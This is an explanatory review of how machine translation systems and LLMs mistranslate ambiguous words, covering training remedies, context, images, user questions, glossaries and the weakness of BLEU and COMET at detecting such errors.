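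The low score suggests that small models have not solved the problem, but it doesn't show how well the best ones perform. On lexEN, too, accuracy varied with the model's price and how much it reasoned before answering. A free translation app that runs a small model to save money may therefore make many more wrong-sense errors than the leading LLMs.

### English meanings in other languages

The errors described so far come from confusing two senses of the same source word. An LLM can also confuse a source word with a similar word in another language that has a different meaning. Translators call such pairs false friends. For example, German *Gift* means poison, but a model trained on far more English than German might associate it with presents.

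Cahyawijaya and colleagues built a test of false friends, StingrayBench, in 2024. According to a summary by Sumanathilaka and colleagues, the LLMs made persistent errors and were biased toward the languages with more training text. The systems at WMT in 2025 averaged 92.5% on false friends between English and Russian, and GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 made no mistakes, but that category had only eight items.

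An LLM can give a word in another language the senses of its English translation, even when the two words look nothing alike. French *cravate* means a necktie, so it correctly translates "tie" in a sentence about clothes, but an LLM that treats the two words as equivalent may also use *cravate* for other kinds of tie. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote, in French, that someone had used a necktie to pull a horse's saddle.

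They measured this tendency in 16 models and nine languages:

1. They took the 100 English words with the most senses in WordNet and had GPT-4o translate each one into a single word in the other language.
2. They asked each model, in that language, for five different meanings of the translated word, with examples.
3. A second LLM compared the meanings with dictionary entries and rejected any that the dictionary did not support.

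The second LLM rejected 20% to 41% of the meanings, depending on the model. Of the rejected meanings that the researchers checked, about 70% fit the English word, so many of them probably came from English. If that share is about the same for every model, 14% to 29% of all the meanings belonged to the English word but not to its translation.

These figures are not error rates for translation. Each model had to give five meanings even if the word had fewer, so it often had to invent some. For a word with three dictionary meanings, even a perfect speaker would have two of the five answers rejected. The second LLM agreed with native speakers only about 77% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

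The strongest models were not clearly better than the rest, and results varied greatly by language. The rejection rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 15% in Italian and 44% in Spanish, and for GPT-4.1 it was 14% and 43%. It seems unlikely that these models are so much worse at Spanish than at Italian. Badanin and colleagues suggest that Spanish may have borrowed more meanings from English, or that their Spanish dictionary entries were less complete. In either case, the test would have rejected some meanings that Spanish speakers use.

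## Can training be changed so that rare senses are translated correctly?

Changes to training can help a system translate rare senses, most clearly those missing from its original training data. The gains have usually been small, though, and some methods make translations of common senses worse. Researchers have added sense information to the input, collected extra sentences that contain rare senses, and changed the pretraining that comes before a system learns to translate.

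### Sense vectors in the input

A translation system normally starts with the same vector for "bank" in every sentence. One remedy is to add a second vector that depends on the word's sense. Rios and colleagues tried this in 2017 on the recurrent systems they tested with ContraWSD.

One study used a program that builds its own sense inventory from untranslated text. The program links each word to the 200 words with the most similar vectors and splits these neighbours into clusters, each of which counts as a sense. For "table", one cluster might contain "desk" and "bench", and another "chart" and "list". The program then labelled the German words with these senses, and the translation system learned a vector for each label and joined it to the word's own vector.

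Accuracy on ContraWSD rose from 71.0% to 71.4% for German to English and fell from 70.2% to 70.0% for German to French. The English gain is about 31 of 7,243 items, so it could be due to chance. For senses that occurred at most 20 times in training, accuracy rose from 31% to 37% into English but fell from 49% to 46% into French. BLEU fell from 17.1 to 16.9 into English and stayed at 14.6 into French. Rios and colleagues kept the total size of the input vectors constant, so adding the label shrank the word's own vector, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

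A single label can also mislead the system if it is wrong. Pu, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating Weakly Supervised Word Sense Disambiguation into Neural Machine Translation*, let a recurrent system weigh several senses instead:

1. For each occurrence of an English noun or verb with more than one WordNet sense, they averaged the vectors of the eight words around it.
2. They sorted the occurrences into clusters by the similarity of these averages, starting with one cluster for each WordNet definition.
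3. They dissolved every cluster with fewer than ten occurrences and moved its members to the nearest larger one.
4. During translation, the system gave each remaining sense a weight ω according to how well it fitted the sentence. It then added the weighted average of the sense vectors μ to the word's vector:

μ = ω₁μ₁ + ω₂μ₂ + …

This raised BLEU by 0.8 to 1.2 points for translation from English into French, German, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The French score rose from 34.6 to 35.8, but it was only 34.5 when the system was given just the most likely sense. The statistical systems of 2007 had likewise improved when they could weigh a sense prediction against other evidence.

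The clusters account for only part of the gain. A version that learned its sense vectors without them still gained 0.7 points in French. The full version also started from word vectors already trained on other text, which may explain some of the remaining gain.

Pu and colleagues measured the effect on ambiguous words by counting how many nouns and verbs matched the human translation. The share that matched rose by 2.5 percentage points in French and 3.6 in Spanish. Much of this gain probably came from moderately common senses, because step 3 leaves the rarest ones without vectors of their own. Pu and colleagues justified that step by saying such senses are "difficult to translate anyway".

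In *Handling Homographs in Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Lu and Neubig (2017) added a small network that processed the whole sentence and produced a context vector for each word, which the system combined with the word's usual input vector. The method did not use a sense inventory. Their original system translated "room" in "The couch takes up a lot of room" as French *chambre* (a bedroom), while the new one correctly translated it as *place*.

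From English to German, the F1-score for ambiguous words rose from 40.1 to 42.6, while the score for all words rose from 54.7 to 55.3. The gains for ambiguous words were about half as large for French and Chinese. BLEU rose by 0.6 to 0.8 points in the three languages.

These were all recurrent systems. A Transformer's encoder already mixes information from the sentence into each word's vector, so a separate context vector should add less. Campolungo and colleagues, who studied ways to reduce sense bias in Transformers, write that neither this method nor the one from Rios and colleagues works well in Transformers. But extra training of the encoder may still help. Wang, Peng and Liu pretrained an encoder to handle ambiguous words and attached it to a Transformer (*Learning Homographic Disambiguation Representation for Neural Machine Translation*, 2023). They reported BLEU gains of up to 2.3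 points in tests on four translation directions.

### Using sense labels only in training

Labelling the input means that a program has to label each new sentence before the system can translate it. Campolungo and colleagues avoided this step by using the labels only in training, and they used the human translations to make the labels more accurate.

Suppose the training data pairs "The energy comes from a distant plant" with an Italian sentence that contains *impianto*. A word sense disambiguation (WSD) program estimates how likely each sense of "plant" and each sense of *impianto* is. The method then keeps only the senses that BabelNet lists for both words and picks the one with the highest combined score. *Impianto* can't mean a plant that grows, so the method rejects that sense even if the program scored it highest for the English word.

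The system then sees each training sentence in a plain version, x′, and in a version with a sense vector after each labelled noun, x″. With y as the human translation, training reduces

loss = −log p(y | x′) − log p(y | x″) + D

The logarithms are the usual penalties for giving the human translation a low probability. D measures how much the system's predictions differ between the two versions. Reducing D trains the system to translate the plain sentence as if it had the label, so users don't need to supply labels later.

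Campolungo and colleagues tested this on standard Transformers from English into German, French and Spanish. On the 3,000 German test sentences with the most misleading words, the error rate fell from 12.3% to 11.2%, about 31 fewer errors. In one corrected sentence, about the first letter of a word, the original system had translated "letter" as *Brief* (a written message). BLEU rose from 26.3 to 27.3 in German, 38.1 to 38.5 in French and 32.8 to 33.2 in Spanish.

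The gain is small, but it seems to come from the labels and not just from the extra training. Replacing each label with a random sense of the same word gave an error rate of 12.6%. Using the WSD program's labels without checking them against the translation gave 13.1%, which is worse than using no labels.

On DiBiMT, accuracy rose from 24.0% to 25.0% in German but fell from 26.4% to 25.8% in Spanish. The results may be mixed because the researchers labelled only nouns, while DiBiMT also tests verbs. More fundamentally, labels can't help the system learn a translation that never appears in its parallel corpus.

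### Finding sentences with the missing sense

Hangya and colleagues dealt with that limit by looking for rare senses in untranslated German text, which is much easier to get than translations. They relied on XLM-R, an encoder that learned from untranslated text in many languages and gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings across languages. For English "bank" in a sentence about a river, their method works like this:

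1. XLM-R produces a vector for "bank" in that sentence.
2. A program compares it with the vectors of words in two million sentences from German Wikipedia and keeps the five closest matches. One might be *Ufer* in *Ich gehe am Ufer entlang*.
3. The program replaces *Ufer* with a marker, and a German-to-English system translates the rest: "I walk along the", followed by the marker.
4. The program puts "bank" in place of the marker in the English sentence and restores *Ufer* in the German one.
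5. The English-to-German system trains further on these new pairs together with the original data.

Back-translation makes training pairs by translating target-language text back into the source language. Ordinary back-translation might have rendered *Ufer* as "shore", which would teach the system nothing about "bank", but the marker prevents this.

Hangya and colleagues tested the method on their two reduced versions of the MuCoW training data, one without the rarest senses and one with a tenth of the examples. The table gives F1-scores for a standard Transformer before and after it trained on about 250,000 new pairs:

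| Training data and senses tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest senses removed: missing senses | 17.1 | 34.8 |
| Rarest senses removed: all senses | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| A tenth of the examples: senses with up to 20% of a word's uses | 35.5 | 47.0 |
| A tenth of the examples: senses with 20–40% | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| A tenth of the examples: all senses | 74.6 | 75.9 |

The score for missing senses doubled, the clearest improvement from any of these methods. The system now translated the "bank" where the workers knelt as *Ufer* (a riverbank) instead of *Banken* (financial banks), and the "watch" in "the soldiers of the watch" as *Wache* (a guard) instead of *Uhr* (a timepiece). BLEU rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points because few other words changed.

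For the missing senses, the search's five closest matches included a correct translation only 35% of the time. In a sentence about an accelerator pedal, the system originally used a word for a particle accelerator. After the extra training, it wrote *Bremspedal* (brake pedal). The search had probably found a word from the right subject with the wrong meaning.

The test also favoured the method, because Hangya and colleagues searched for matches to the English sentences they later used for testing. They didn't use the human translations, but the new training data was tailored to the senses in the test. A translation company could do the same for a large document if it had time to retrain the system first. An online service would have to collect the sentences in advance, without knowing which senses its users will need.

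Another of their experiments gives some idea of how well that would work. They collected sentences for every German translation that BabelNet lists for an ambiguous word, whether or not the translation fitted the test sentence. The score for missing senses then rose only to 25.2, a gain less than half as large as the original one.

### Pretraining with the correct sense

Iyer and colleagues also proposed a remedy for the pretraining they had criticised, in which a program swaps words for dictionary translations regardless of sense. If a word has several translations, the usual method picks one at random. Theirs chooses by sense:

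1. A WSD program identifies the sense of each noun, verb or other content word.
2. BabelNet supplies translations for that sense.
3. A further step puts the translation into the right grammatical form, such as the plural, where a dictionary makes this possible.
4. The program replaces about a tenth of the words, and a Transformer learns to restore the sentence.

The system was trained on translations at the same time, so it also learned to translate between English and each of Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian. Random replacements scored 24.4 on a version of BLEU for translation out of English, while the method scored 25.6. The method also scored 0.7 points higher than random replacements for translation into English.

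The effect on DiBiMT was smaller. Among Italian verb translations that matched a word list, the share that were correct rose only from 15.3% to 17.7%, and accuracy on nouns hardly changed. In one sentence, the original system translated "edge" as the Italian *margine* (a border), while the new one correctly used *vantaggio* (an advantage).

The method also depends on good dictionaries and WSD programs. For Hindi and Persian, 45% of the identified senses had no BabelNet translation in either language, and the score for translation out of English fell from 22.8 to 22.0. Adding translations of synonyms and broader terms raised the score only to 22.7.

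Labelling the text is slow, too. The more accurate of their two WSD programs took three hours to label 330,000 sentences on one graphics card. At that rate, labelling the 7.5 million untranslated English sentences alone would take nearly three days.

### The cost to common senses

The simplest way to help a rare sense would be to give the system more examples of it, but this can damage common senses. In the earlier illustration, a sense had 2% of a word's uses and the context favoured it by ten to one, which gave it a probability of 17%. Suppose a developer adds examples until the sense has 20% of the uses in the training data:

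(20 / 80) × 10 = 200 / 80

The probability of the rare sense is now 71%, so the system chooses it in every such sentence. In ordinary text, the rare sense is still correct only 17% of the time, so the error rate in these sentences rises from 17% to 83%.

Raising a rare sense's share of the training examples to 20% would be right for texts in which it actually has 20% of the uses, such as a shipping newspaper for the port sense of "call". For general use, it is safer to add examples of all the senses and keep each sense's share about what it was. The system can then learn which contexts go with the rare sense without raising its estimate of how common that sense is.

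Hangya and colleagues also looked for examples of common senses, but their system probably still got worse at senses it had already learned. In the test with missing senses, about 10,500 of the 25,300 items had a missing sense, and the score for these rose by 17.7 points. The overall score rose by only 2.8 points, whereas it should have risen by roughly four to seven if the system had done as well as before on the other items, depending on how the F1-score treats unmatched translations.

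One of their examples shows how this can happen. In "A lover finds his mistress asleep on a mossy bank", both the human translator and the original system used *Bank*, the German word for a bench. After the extra training, the system used *Ufer*, the word for a riverbank. An English reader might not think of a bench either, but by the test's answer key, the training had turned a correct translation into a wrong one.

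The damage was worse when Hangya and colleagues searched for new sentences with older word vectors, which ignore context because each word has the same vector in every sentence. In the data with a tenth of the examples, the score for the rarest senses rose from 35.5 to 37.7, but the score for all senses fell from 74.6 to 73.8.

Training a system to handle one kind of ambiguity may reduce its general translation quality. *Translate With Care* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual translation model to handle pronouns slightly lowered its scores on general text. The sense-based methods mostly avoided this loss, probably because their training data also included ordinary translations.

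### Do the gains last with more data?

A method that helps a small system may be unnecessary for one trained on enough examples, but the evidence is mixed. When Pu and colleagues increased their training data from 500,000 sentence pairs to 5.3 million for French and 3.9 million for Spanish, their method still raised BLEU by 1.1 to 1.5 points. However, their systems were recurrent, and they did not repeat their count of correctly translated nouns and verbs on the larger data.

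The advantage of Iyer and colleagues' sense-based pretraining depended on the amount of parallel text. It was 3 to 4 points with up to 100,000 sentence pairs per language and about 5 points with 250,000 to 500,000, then shrank as the data grew to 1.5 million pairs. With enough real translations, the system could apparently recover from the wrong replacements in its pretraining. Many commercial systems probably have far more data than this, so they might gain little.

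Campolungo and colleagues compared their method with OPUS, which has the same design and number of parameters as their own Transformer but was trained on much more data. On the 2022 version of DiBiMT, OPUS scored 28.0% in German and 36.7% in Spanish, while their system scored 25.0% and 25.8%. The additional data therefore helped more than the sense labels, especially in Spanish. Adding the labels to OPUS would have better tested whether the two help together, but the researchers trained their own system because OPUS had been trained on some of their test sentences.

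### Training large language models on rare senses

An LLM that already knows many senses from untranslated text may need only a few translated examples of each. Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *LexMatcher*, built a training set on this principle for Meta's LLaMA 2:

1. They took word pairs from bilingual dictionaries, such as an English word and one of its German translations.
2. They went through a large parallel corpus, starting with the best translations, and kept a sentence pair if it contained a dictionary pair that they had found fewer than three times so far.
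3. For nouns and verbs with more than three senses, they had ChatGPT write sentence pairs for the senses that were still missing.

About a million training examples remained for translation between English and each of Chinese, German and Russian, in both directions. The remaining German sentences were only 0.08% of the original corpus. ChatGPT supplied about 200 pairs for German and 2,200 for Chinese, so nearly all the examples came from human translations or other existing text.

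The table compares the resulting models with the 2023 DiBiMT results for DeepL and the largest model of the original LLaMA series:

| System | Chinese | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 58% | 77% | 68% |
| LLaMA (65 billion), five sample translations | 42% | 63% | 66% |
| LLaMA 2 (7 billion), trained on the selected sentences | 53% | 63% | 68% |
| LLaMA 2 (13 billion), trained on the selected sentences | 59% | 67% | 70% |

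The 13-billion-parameter model beat a LLaMA model five times its size in all three languages, and was slightly ahead of DeepL in Chinese and Russian. Sense-based methods had done much worse with small Transformers. But the comparison doesn't include LLaMA 2 without the new training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from choosing sentences by sense. The training also improved the model's translation in general. On English-to-German translation, the smaller model's BLEU score rose from 19.0 to 33.6. ALMA, another LLaMA 2 model of the same size fine-tuned for translation, scored 30.3.

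Limiting each word pair to about three examples makes rare senses nearly as common as frequent ones in the training set. By the earlier calculation, this should make a system overuse rare senses, yet overall quality improved. A likely reason is that LLaMA 2 had already learned how common each sense is from vast amounts of ordinary text, and a million examples were too few to undo that. Yin and colleagues did not report separate results for common and rare senses, so some common senses may still have been translated less accurately than before.

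Yin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning an LLM on large amounts of parallel text can make it translate worse. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* describes the danger as "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses abilities from its original training. If an LLM's advantage on rare senses comes from untranslated text, careless fine-tuning could remove that advantage.

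*Enhancing Large Language Models' Machine Translation via Dynamic Focus Anchoring* (2025) reports more accurate translations for several language pairs with a method that starts by identifying the difficult words in a sentence, including polysemous ones. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model that represents each word as a weighted mixture of several sense vectors, and trains it on sentence pairs so that equivalent words in two languages have similar mixtures. These vectors are not dictionary senses, so better agreement between languages would not necessarily mean fewer wrong-sense errors.

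The largest recent gains come from a labelling task rather than translation. *When a Name Is Not a Name* (Shuvo, 2026) studied Bangla words that are both personal names and ordinary nouns, such as Maya, a girl's name that also means affection. Each test sentence used one of these words twice, once as a name and once as an ordinary noun, and the model had to label both uses. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small LLM, labelled the name as an ordinary noun 63% of the time. After training on about 1,200 sentences with written explanations of the correct labels, it never made that mistake in the test. For two other small models, the rate fell from 65% to 3% and from 100% to 4%.

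The test shows that a small model can lose a strong preference for the common meaning after very little training. But most sentences in the data contained a name, and each was written to contrast two meanings, so the test can't show whether the trained models would now treat other words as names in ordinary Bangla text.

No model trained in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters, and the strongest LLMs of 2026 probably make far fewer wrong-sense errors to begin with. The methods are more likely to be useful for small models, for languages with little parallel text and for specialised subjects in which a normally rare sense is common.

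## What helps when the sentence alone does not settle the sense?

When a sentence doesn't settle a word's sense, a translation system needs information from somewhere else, such as earlier sentences, a picture, the user or a glossary. For example, the French translation of "It's a little steeper than I was expecting" should use *cher* if the speaker means a price and *raide* if the speaker means a slope. Every reader has the knowledge to understand "pen" in Bar-Hillel's "The box was in the pen", but even a well-informed reader would have to guess the sense of "steeper", so better training on single sentences can't solve the problem.

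### Earlier sentences

The "steeper" sentence comes from a test in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* (Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues, 2017). The correct translation is *cher* if the previous sentence is "So what do you say to £50?" and *raide* if it is "How are your feet holding up?" The test has 100 pairs of items like these and uses contrastive scoring, as ContraWSD does. Each translation is correct in one item and wrong in the other, so a system that ignores the previous sentence scores exactly 50%.

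Bawden and colleagues trained recurrent systems on about 29 million pairs of film subtitles and tested their word choice. Systems that joined the previous sentence to the current one scored 52% and 53%, and those with a separate encoder for the previous English sentence scored up to 53.5%. The best system scored 57%. It had the separate encoder and translated both sentences, and the researchers then discarded the first translation. The same system scored 72.5% on a similar test of pronouns, so it could use the previous sentence but rarely used it to choose the right word.

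LLMs have since done much better on these items. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* tested 12 of them, along with a small NLLB-200 model. Each LLM received both English sentences, a French translation of the first, and two candidate translations of the second. On the half of the items not used to develop the prompts, GPT-4o chose correctly 94% of the time. NLLB-200 scored 54%, but it produced its own translation, and the researchers counted the candidate more similar to that translation as its choice.

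Asking the best models to reason step by step made little difference. GPT-4o rose from 94% to 96%, while GPT-4 fell from 92% to 91%. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 88% to 78%. When the models wrote their own translations, GPT-4o's BLEU score stayed at 54 and GPT-4's rose from 51 to 54. BLEU measures the whole sentence, so these scores don't show whether the translation of the ambiguous word improved.

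The high scores probably overstate how well LLMs use context to choose a sense, because some items test only consistent wording. In one, "What's crazy about me?" comes before "Is this crazy?" French *dingue* and *fou* both mean "crazy", and the correct answer is whichever word appears in the translation of the first sentence. A model can pass by copying that word. The step-by-step prompt even included an instruction to look for the same text in the first English sentence. Looking for repeated text doesn't help with "steeper", because the word appears in neither of the earlier sentences.

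### Pictures

A caption or a sign may have no earlier text, but it often comes with a picture. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) introduced CoMMuTE, a set of 155 ambiguous English sentences, to test whether systems use pictures. Each sentence has two pictures and two translations in each of French, German and Czech. For example, "We'll have to get rid of that mole" comes with a picture of a mark on the skin (*grain de beauté* in French) and one of an animal (*taupe*).

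For each picture, the system passes if the correct translation has a perplexity no higher than the wrong one's. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text:

PPL(y) = (q(y₁) × q(y₂) × … × q(y_N))^(−1/N)

Here q is the probability of each token and N is the number of tokens. The exponent averages over the tokens, so a translation with *grain de beauté* isn't penalized just for being longer. As with the "steeper" items, a system that ignores the extra information scores 50%.

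Three earlier systems that accepted pictures scored between 49% and 51%, so the pictures gave them almost no help. These systems were trained mainly on Multi30k, a collection of 29,000 translated picture captions. Futeral and colleagues found that only about 2% of the captions in its French test sets needed the picture. A system could therefore learn to translate captions well without using the pictures.

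One remedy was to hide a quarter of the words in English captions and train the system to restore them using the picture, while it also learned to translate. The system scored 67.1% in French, 59.0% in German and 55.6% in Czech. Without the hidden-word training, it scored 52.0% in French.

Recent general-purpose models use pictures better from the start, but training them on captions can undo some of this advantage. *Improving Visual Sensitivity of LLMs on Multimodal Machine Translation* (Mąka, Andruszkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on English-to-German translation. Ordinary fine-tuning on Multi30k raised its average BLEU score on captions from 34.8 to 39.0 but lowered its CoMMuTE score from 75.3% to 69.3%.

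Mąka and colleagues then measured how much each token in the human translations depended on the picture:

log [q(token | sentence, earlier tokens, picture) / q(token | sentence, earlier tokens)]

One training method gives each token a value that is high if the picture makes the token much more likely. It calculates a second value by comparing the correct picture with a random one, and uses the higher of the two. Multiplying the training penalty by nine for the tokens that depended most on the picture raised the CoMMuTE score to 77.2%. A much simpler method, which deletes random words from the English sentences during training, did almost as well at 76.0%.

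Guessing would get half the items right. If the model guessed whenever it couldn't use the picture, a score of 77% means it used the picture correctly on only about 54% of items (0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77).

Systems also have trouble when they write their own translations. *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) contains 2,500 examples for English-to-Chinese translation in which the meaning depends on a picture. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the two stronger models tested, resolved every ambiguity in only 46.5% of the test items. The failures were not necessarily all wrong-sense errors, because the test also covers idioms and general nouns that the translator has to make more specific. Neither of the two stronger models got more than about 16% of the items with those nouns right.

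A picture should help only if the text leaves the meaning open. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, tested this by sorting about 3,000 English sentences with pictures into three groups. "He sat on the bank of the river" contains an ambiguous word, but the rest of the sentence settles its meaning. "He is holding a bat" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, so it needs the picture. They had Qwen3.5-9B translate the test sentences into Chinese with and without the pictures, and scored the results with COMET, a neural network trained to estimate translation quality:

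| Type of sentence | COMET without picture | COMET with picture |
|---|---|---|
| No ambiguity that affects the translation | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Ambiguity that the text settles | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| Ambiguity that needs the picture | 82.8 | 86.9 |

When translating "The dummies need to be cleaned" into Chinese without a picture, the model used the word for mannequins. Given the picture, it correctly used the word for babies' dummies.

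Processing pictures takes extra computing, so Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from the English text alone whether a sentence needs its picture. It flagged 85% of the sentences that needed one and 12% of those with an ambiguity that the text settled. A rule that flagged every sentence containing a word on a list of ambiguous words did worse, flagging 48% of the first group and 69% of the second. With the classifier, the system used 46% of the pictures and kept about 84% of the improvement in COMET. However, the labels are not always clear-cut, since LLMs proposed most of them and the two students who checked them initially agreed on only 77% of their decisions.

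### Asking the user

A system translating "He is holding a bat" into Chinese could ask the writer, in English, whether the bat is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The writer knows which it is and could answer without knowing any Chinese. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* describes an interactive method of this sort, which Pilault and colleagues proposed in 2023. The questions and answers become part of the LLM's input, as intermediate steps in its reasoning. Such questions are less useful to someone translating a foreign email, who may not know what its writer meant.

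The system also has to determine when to request more information. Wang and colleagues tested how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an LLM, could judge from the text alone which sentences needed a picture. About 91% of the sentences it flagged did need one, but it missed about 27% of all the sentences that needed a picture. It also flagged about 7% of the sentences that didn't need one.

Suppose a system used these judgments to decide when to question the user, and 2% of sentences were truly unclear, as in the Multi30k captions. In 1,000 sentences, it would ask about 15 useful questions and 65 unnecessary ones, and would miss five unclear sentences. In practice, it would probably ask fewer unnecessary questions, because Wang and colleagues' test contains unusually many sentences that look ambiguous but aren't. Still, the rarer unclear sentences are, the larger the share of questions that will be unnecessary.

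If the system doesn't ask about an ambiguous word, it can leave an error that a user who can't read the translation won't notice, whereas an unnecessary question takes the user a few seconds to answer. It may therefore make sense to ask more often about a contract than about a chat message.

### Glossaries

A company may know in advance what a term means in its documents and which translation it wants. It can put this in a glossary and give the glossary to the translation system. Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, compared systems that translated the same texts under three conditions:

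- without a glossary;
- with a proper glossary, such as one that translates "consumption model" as German *Verbrauchsmodell*;
- with random other words from the text and their translations, such as "include" and *aufnehmen*.

The random words are a control, because any correct glossary entry gives the system part of the human translation, which could raise its score even if the entry is not a technical term.

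In the first part of the test, the systems translated sentences from software documentation into German, Russian and Spanish, with only one or two glossary entries per sentence. The best systems used the required translation for more than 97% of the terms. One of these, based on OpenAI's o3 model, used it for 99% of the terms when given the proper glossary but only 49% when given the random words.

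Some of the translations outside the 49% may have been acceptable synonyms rather than wrong senses. The terms were also unusually difficult. They came from data supplied by the software company SAP, and people had needed to correct their machine translations.

Overall translation quality also improved. It was measured with chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on the characters and words it shares with a human translation. The o3 system scored 63.6 without a glossary, 68.1 with random words from the human translation and 71.0 with the proper terms. More than half of the 7.4-point gain therefore came from providing any words from the human translation, and the remaining 2.9 points came from providing the right terms.

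Long documents were harder. In the second part, the systems translated chapters of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports between English and Chinese. The chapters had up to 2,000 English words and the glossaries up to 1,000 entries. The four competing systems used the required terms between 73% and 84% of the time on average. One scored 97% into Chinese but 62% into English.

Some of these misses may be harmless. For full marks, the required translation must appear as often as the source term, so a good translation can lose points if it uses a pronoun instead. The two parts of the test also differ in subject and language, so the lower scores can't be attributed to document length alone.

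### When the glossary is wrong

A glossary entry that suits one text can cause a wrong-sense error in another. If a power company's glossary translates "plant" as Italian *impianto*, the entry will be wrong in a sentence about the plants in the office garden. To avoid the error, a system would have to detect that the entry doesn't apply.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* shows how hard it can be to get LLMs to disregard an entry. For this experiment, researchers at Ohio State University gave new English meanings to 150 Mandarin nouns for animals, fruits, vehicles, occupations and musical instruments. The word for "programmer", for instance, might now mean "apple". The nine models used the new meaning in 75% of responses overall, but the rate depended on how the prompt introduced it:

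| How the prompt introduced the new meaning | Responses that used it |
|---|---|
| With an instruction to ignore newly created rules | 60% |
| As a rule in a language game | 72% |
| As part of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 78% |
| As a plain dictionary entry | 82% |
| With an instruction to use it even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84% |

Even when the prompt told them to ignore the new meaning, seven of the nine models used it more than half the time.

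The 75% is not an error rate, because using the new meaning was correct when the prompt asked for it. The first row is the clearest evidence of errors. The models still adopted the new meaning for 72% of the words that they had translated with their usual meaning in the same sentence before they were given the entry. A bad entry can therefore make a model mistranslate a word that it would otherwise get right.

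The models used the new meaning in 86% of responses when the rest of the sentence fitted it, as when the "programmer" was ripe, and in 64% when the rest fitted the usual meaning. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the prompt lowered the overall rate from 75% to 57%. The rate fell from 64% to 39% in sentences that fitted the usual meaning, but only from 86% to 75% in those that fitted the new one. Tentative wording therefore seems to make the models rely more on the sentence, which a translator would want if an entry might not apply.

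Placing one copy of the entry before the instructions and another after the sentence raised the models' use of it to 87%. Repeating the entry up to five times in the same place didn't increase its use. Even when the prompt said to ignore the new meaning, the models used it 78% of the time with the separated copies, compared with 62% when both copies were in the middle of the prompt.

Letting the models reason before they answered had mixed results. When told to ignore the new meaning, GPT-5.5 used it in 29% of responses without reasoning and in none with reasoning. Two Qwen3 models followed the instruction less often with reasoning, using the new meaning in about 99% of all responses, including those where the prompt had told them to ignore it.

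These results may not carry over to natural rare senses. A model's training data probably never used the Mandarin word for "programmer" to mean "apple", but it may have included many examples of ships calling at ports. A glossary entry for that sense of "call" should therefore be easier for the model to use correctly. A wrong entry could be harder to reject if it gives a real sense of the word, because it would be more plausible than an invented one. The researchers also avoided words with several strong meanings and used only one sentence pattern for each category of noun.

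One recommendation for practical translation is to leave out entries that are known to be unsuitable, since a model may use an entry even when told to ignore it. This is sensible, but someone has to know which entries are unsuitable. For a word like "plant" in a long report, the right entry can change from one paragraph to the next, so it may be safer to list both translations and say when each applies.

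## Do ordinary quality scores and everyday use reveal the error?

Ordinary quality scores do little to reveal wrong-sense errors, because they average over whole translations and one wrong noun barely changes the average. Users often miss the errors too, since many can't read both the original and the translation. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how often the systems in everyday use choose a wrong sense.

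### How BLEU and COMET score a translation

BLEU counts the sequences of up to four words that a system's translation shares with a human one. COMET uses a neural network to predict, from the source and both translations, how highly a person would rate the system's version.

The formula for BLEU is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B lowers the score of a translation that is too short.

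Suppose a system translates 100 sentences of 20 words each and matches the human translation exactly, except for one wrong noun in the middle of a sentence. The wrong noun affects one of the 2,000 single words, two of the 1,900 two-word sequences, three of the 1,800 three-word sequences and four of the 1,700 four-word sequences, so BLEU falls from 100 to 99.9.

BLEU also penalises a good synonym in the same way as a wrong sense. If the human translator wrote *Versò un goccio di whiskey*, then *Versò un bicchierino di whiskey* is just as good but matches only four of the five words. The mistranslation *Versò uno sparo di whiskey*, which uses the word for a gunshot, matches three. It scores lower only because *sparo* needs a different article.

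COMET should handle synonyms better, because its encoder, XLM-R, gives them similar vectors. But researchers usually report its average over a whole test set, which hides rare problems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test sentences contain a rare sense, and a new system translates 60% of these correctly instead of 40%. If each of the ten improved sentences gains 10 points on a scale of 100, the average rises by 0.1 points.

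COMET scores do reflect word-sense errors when a whole test set depends on ambiguous words, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment with sentences that needed a picture. Whether the errors show up therefore depends on the test sentences as well as the score.

### Quality scores compared with DiBiMT

Martelli and colleagues examined whether standard scores agree with DiBiMT about which systems are better. They had the systems translate two widely used collections. Flores-200 consists of sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, while Medline-2022 consists mainly of summaries of biomedical papers. The team scored the translations with BLEU, COMET and two other metrics, then compared each ranking of the systems with the ranking by DiBiMT accuracy. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

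τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. At 0.82, they agree on about 91% of pairs. These are the results for BLEU and COMET:

| Target language | BLEU, Flores-200 | COMET, Flores-200 | BLEU, Medline | COMET, Medline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
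| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Italian | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
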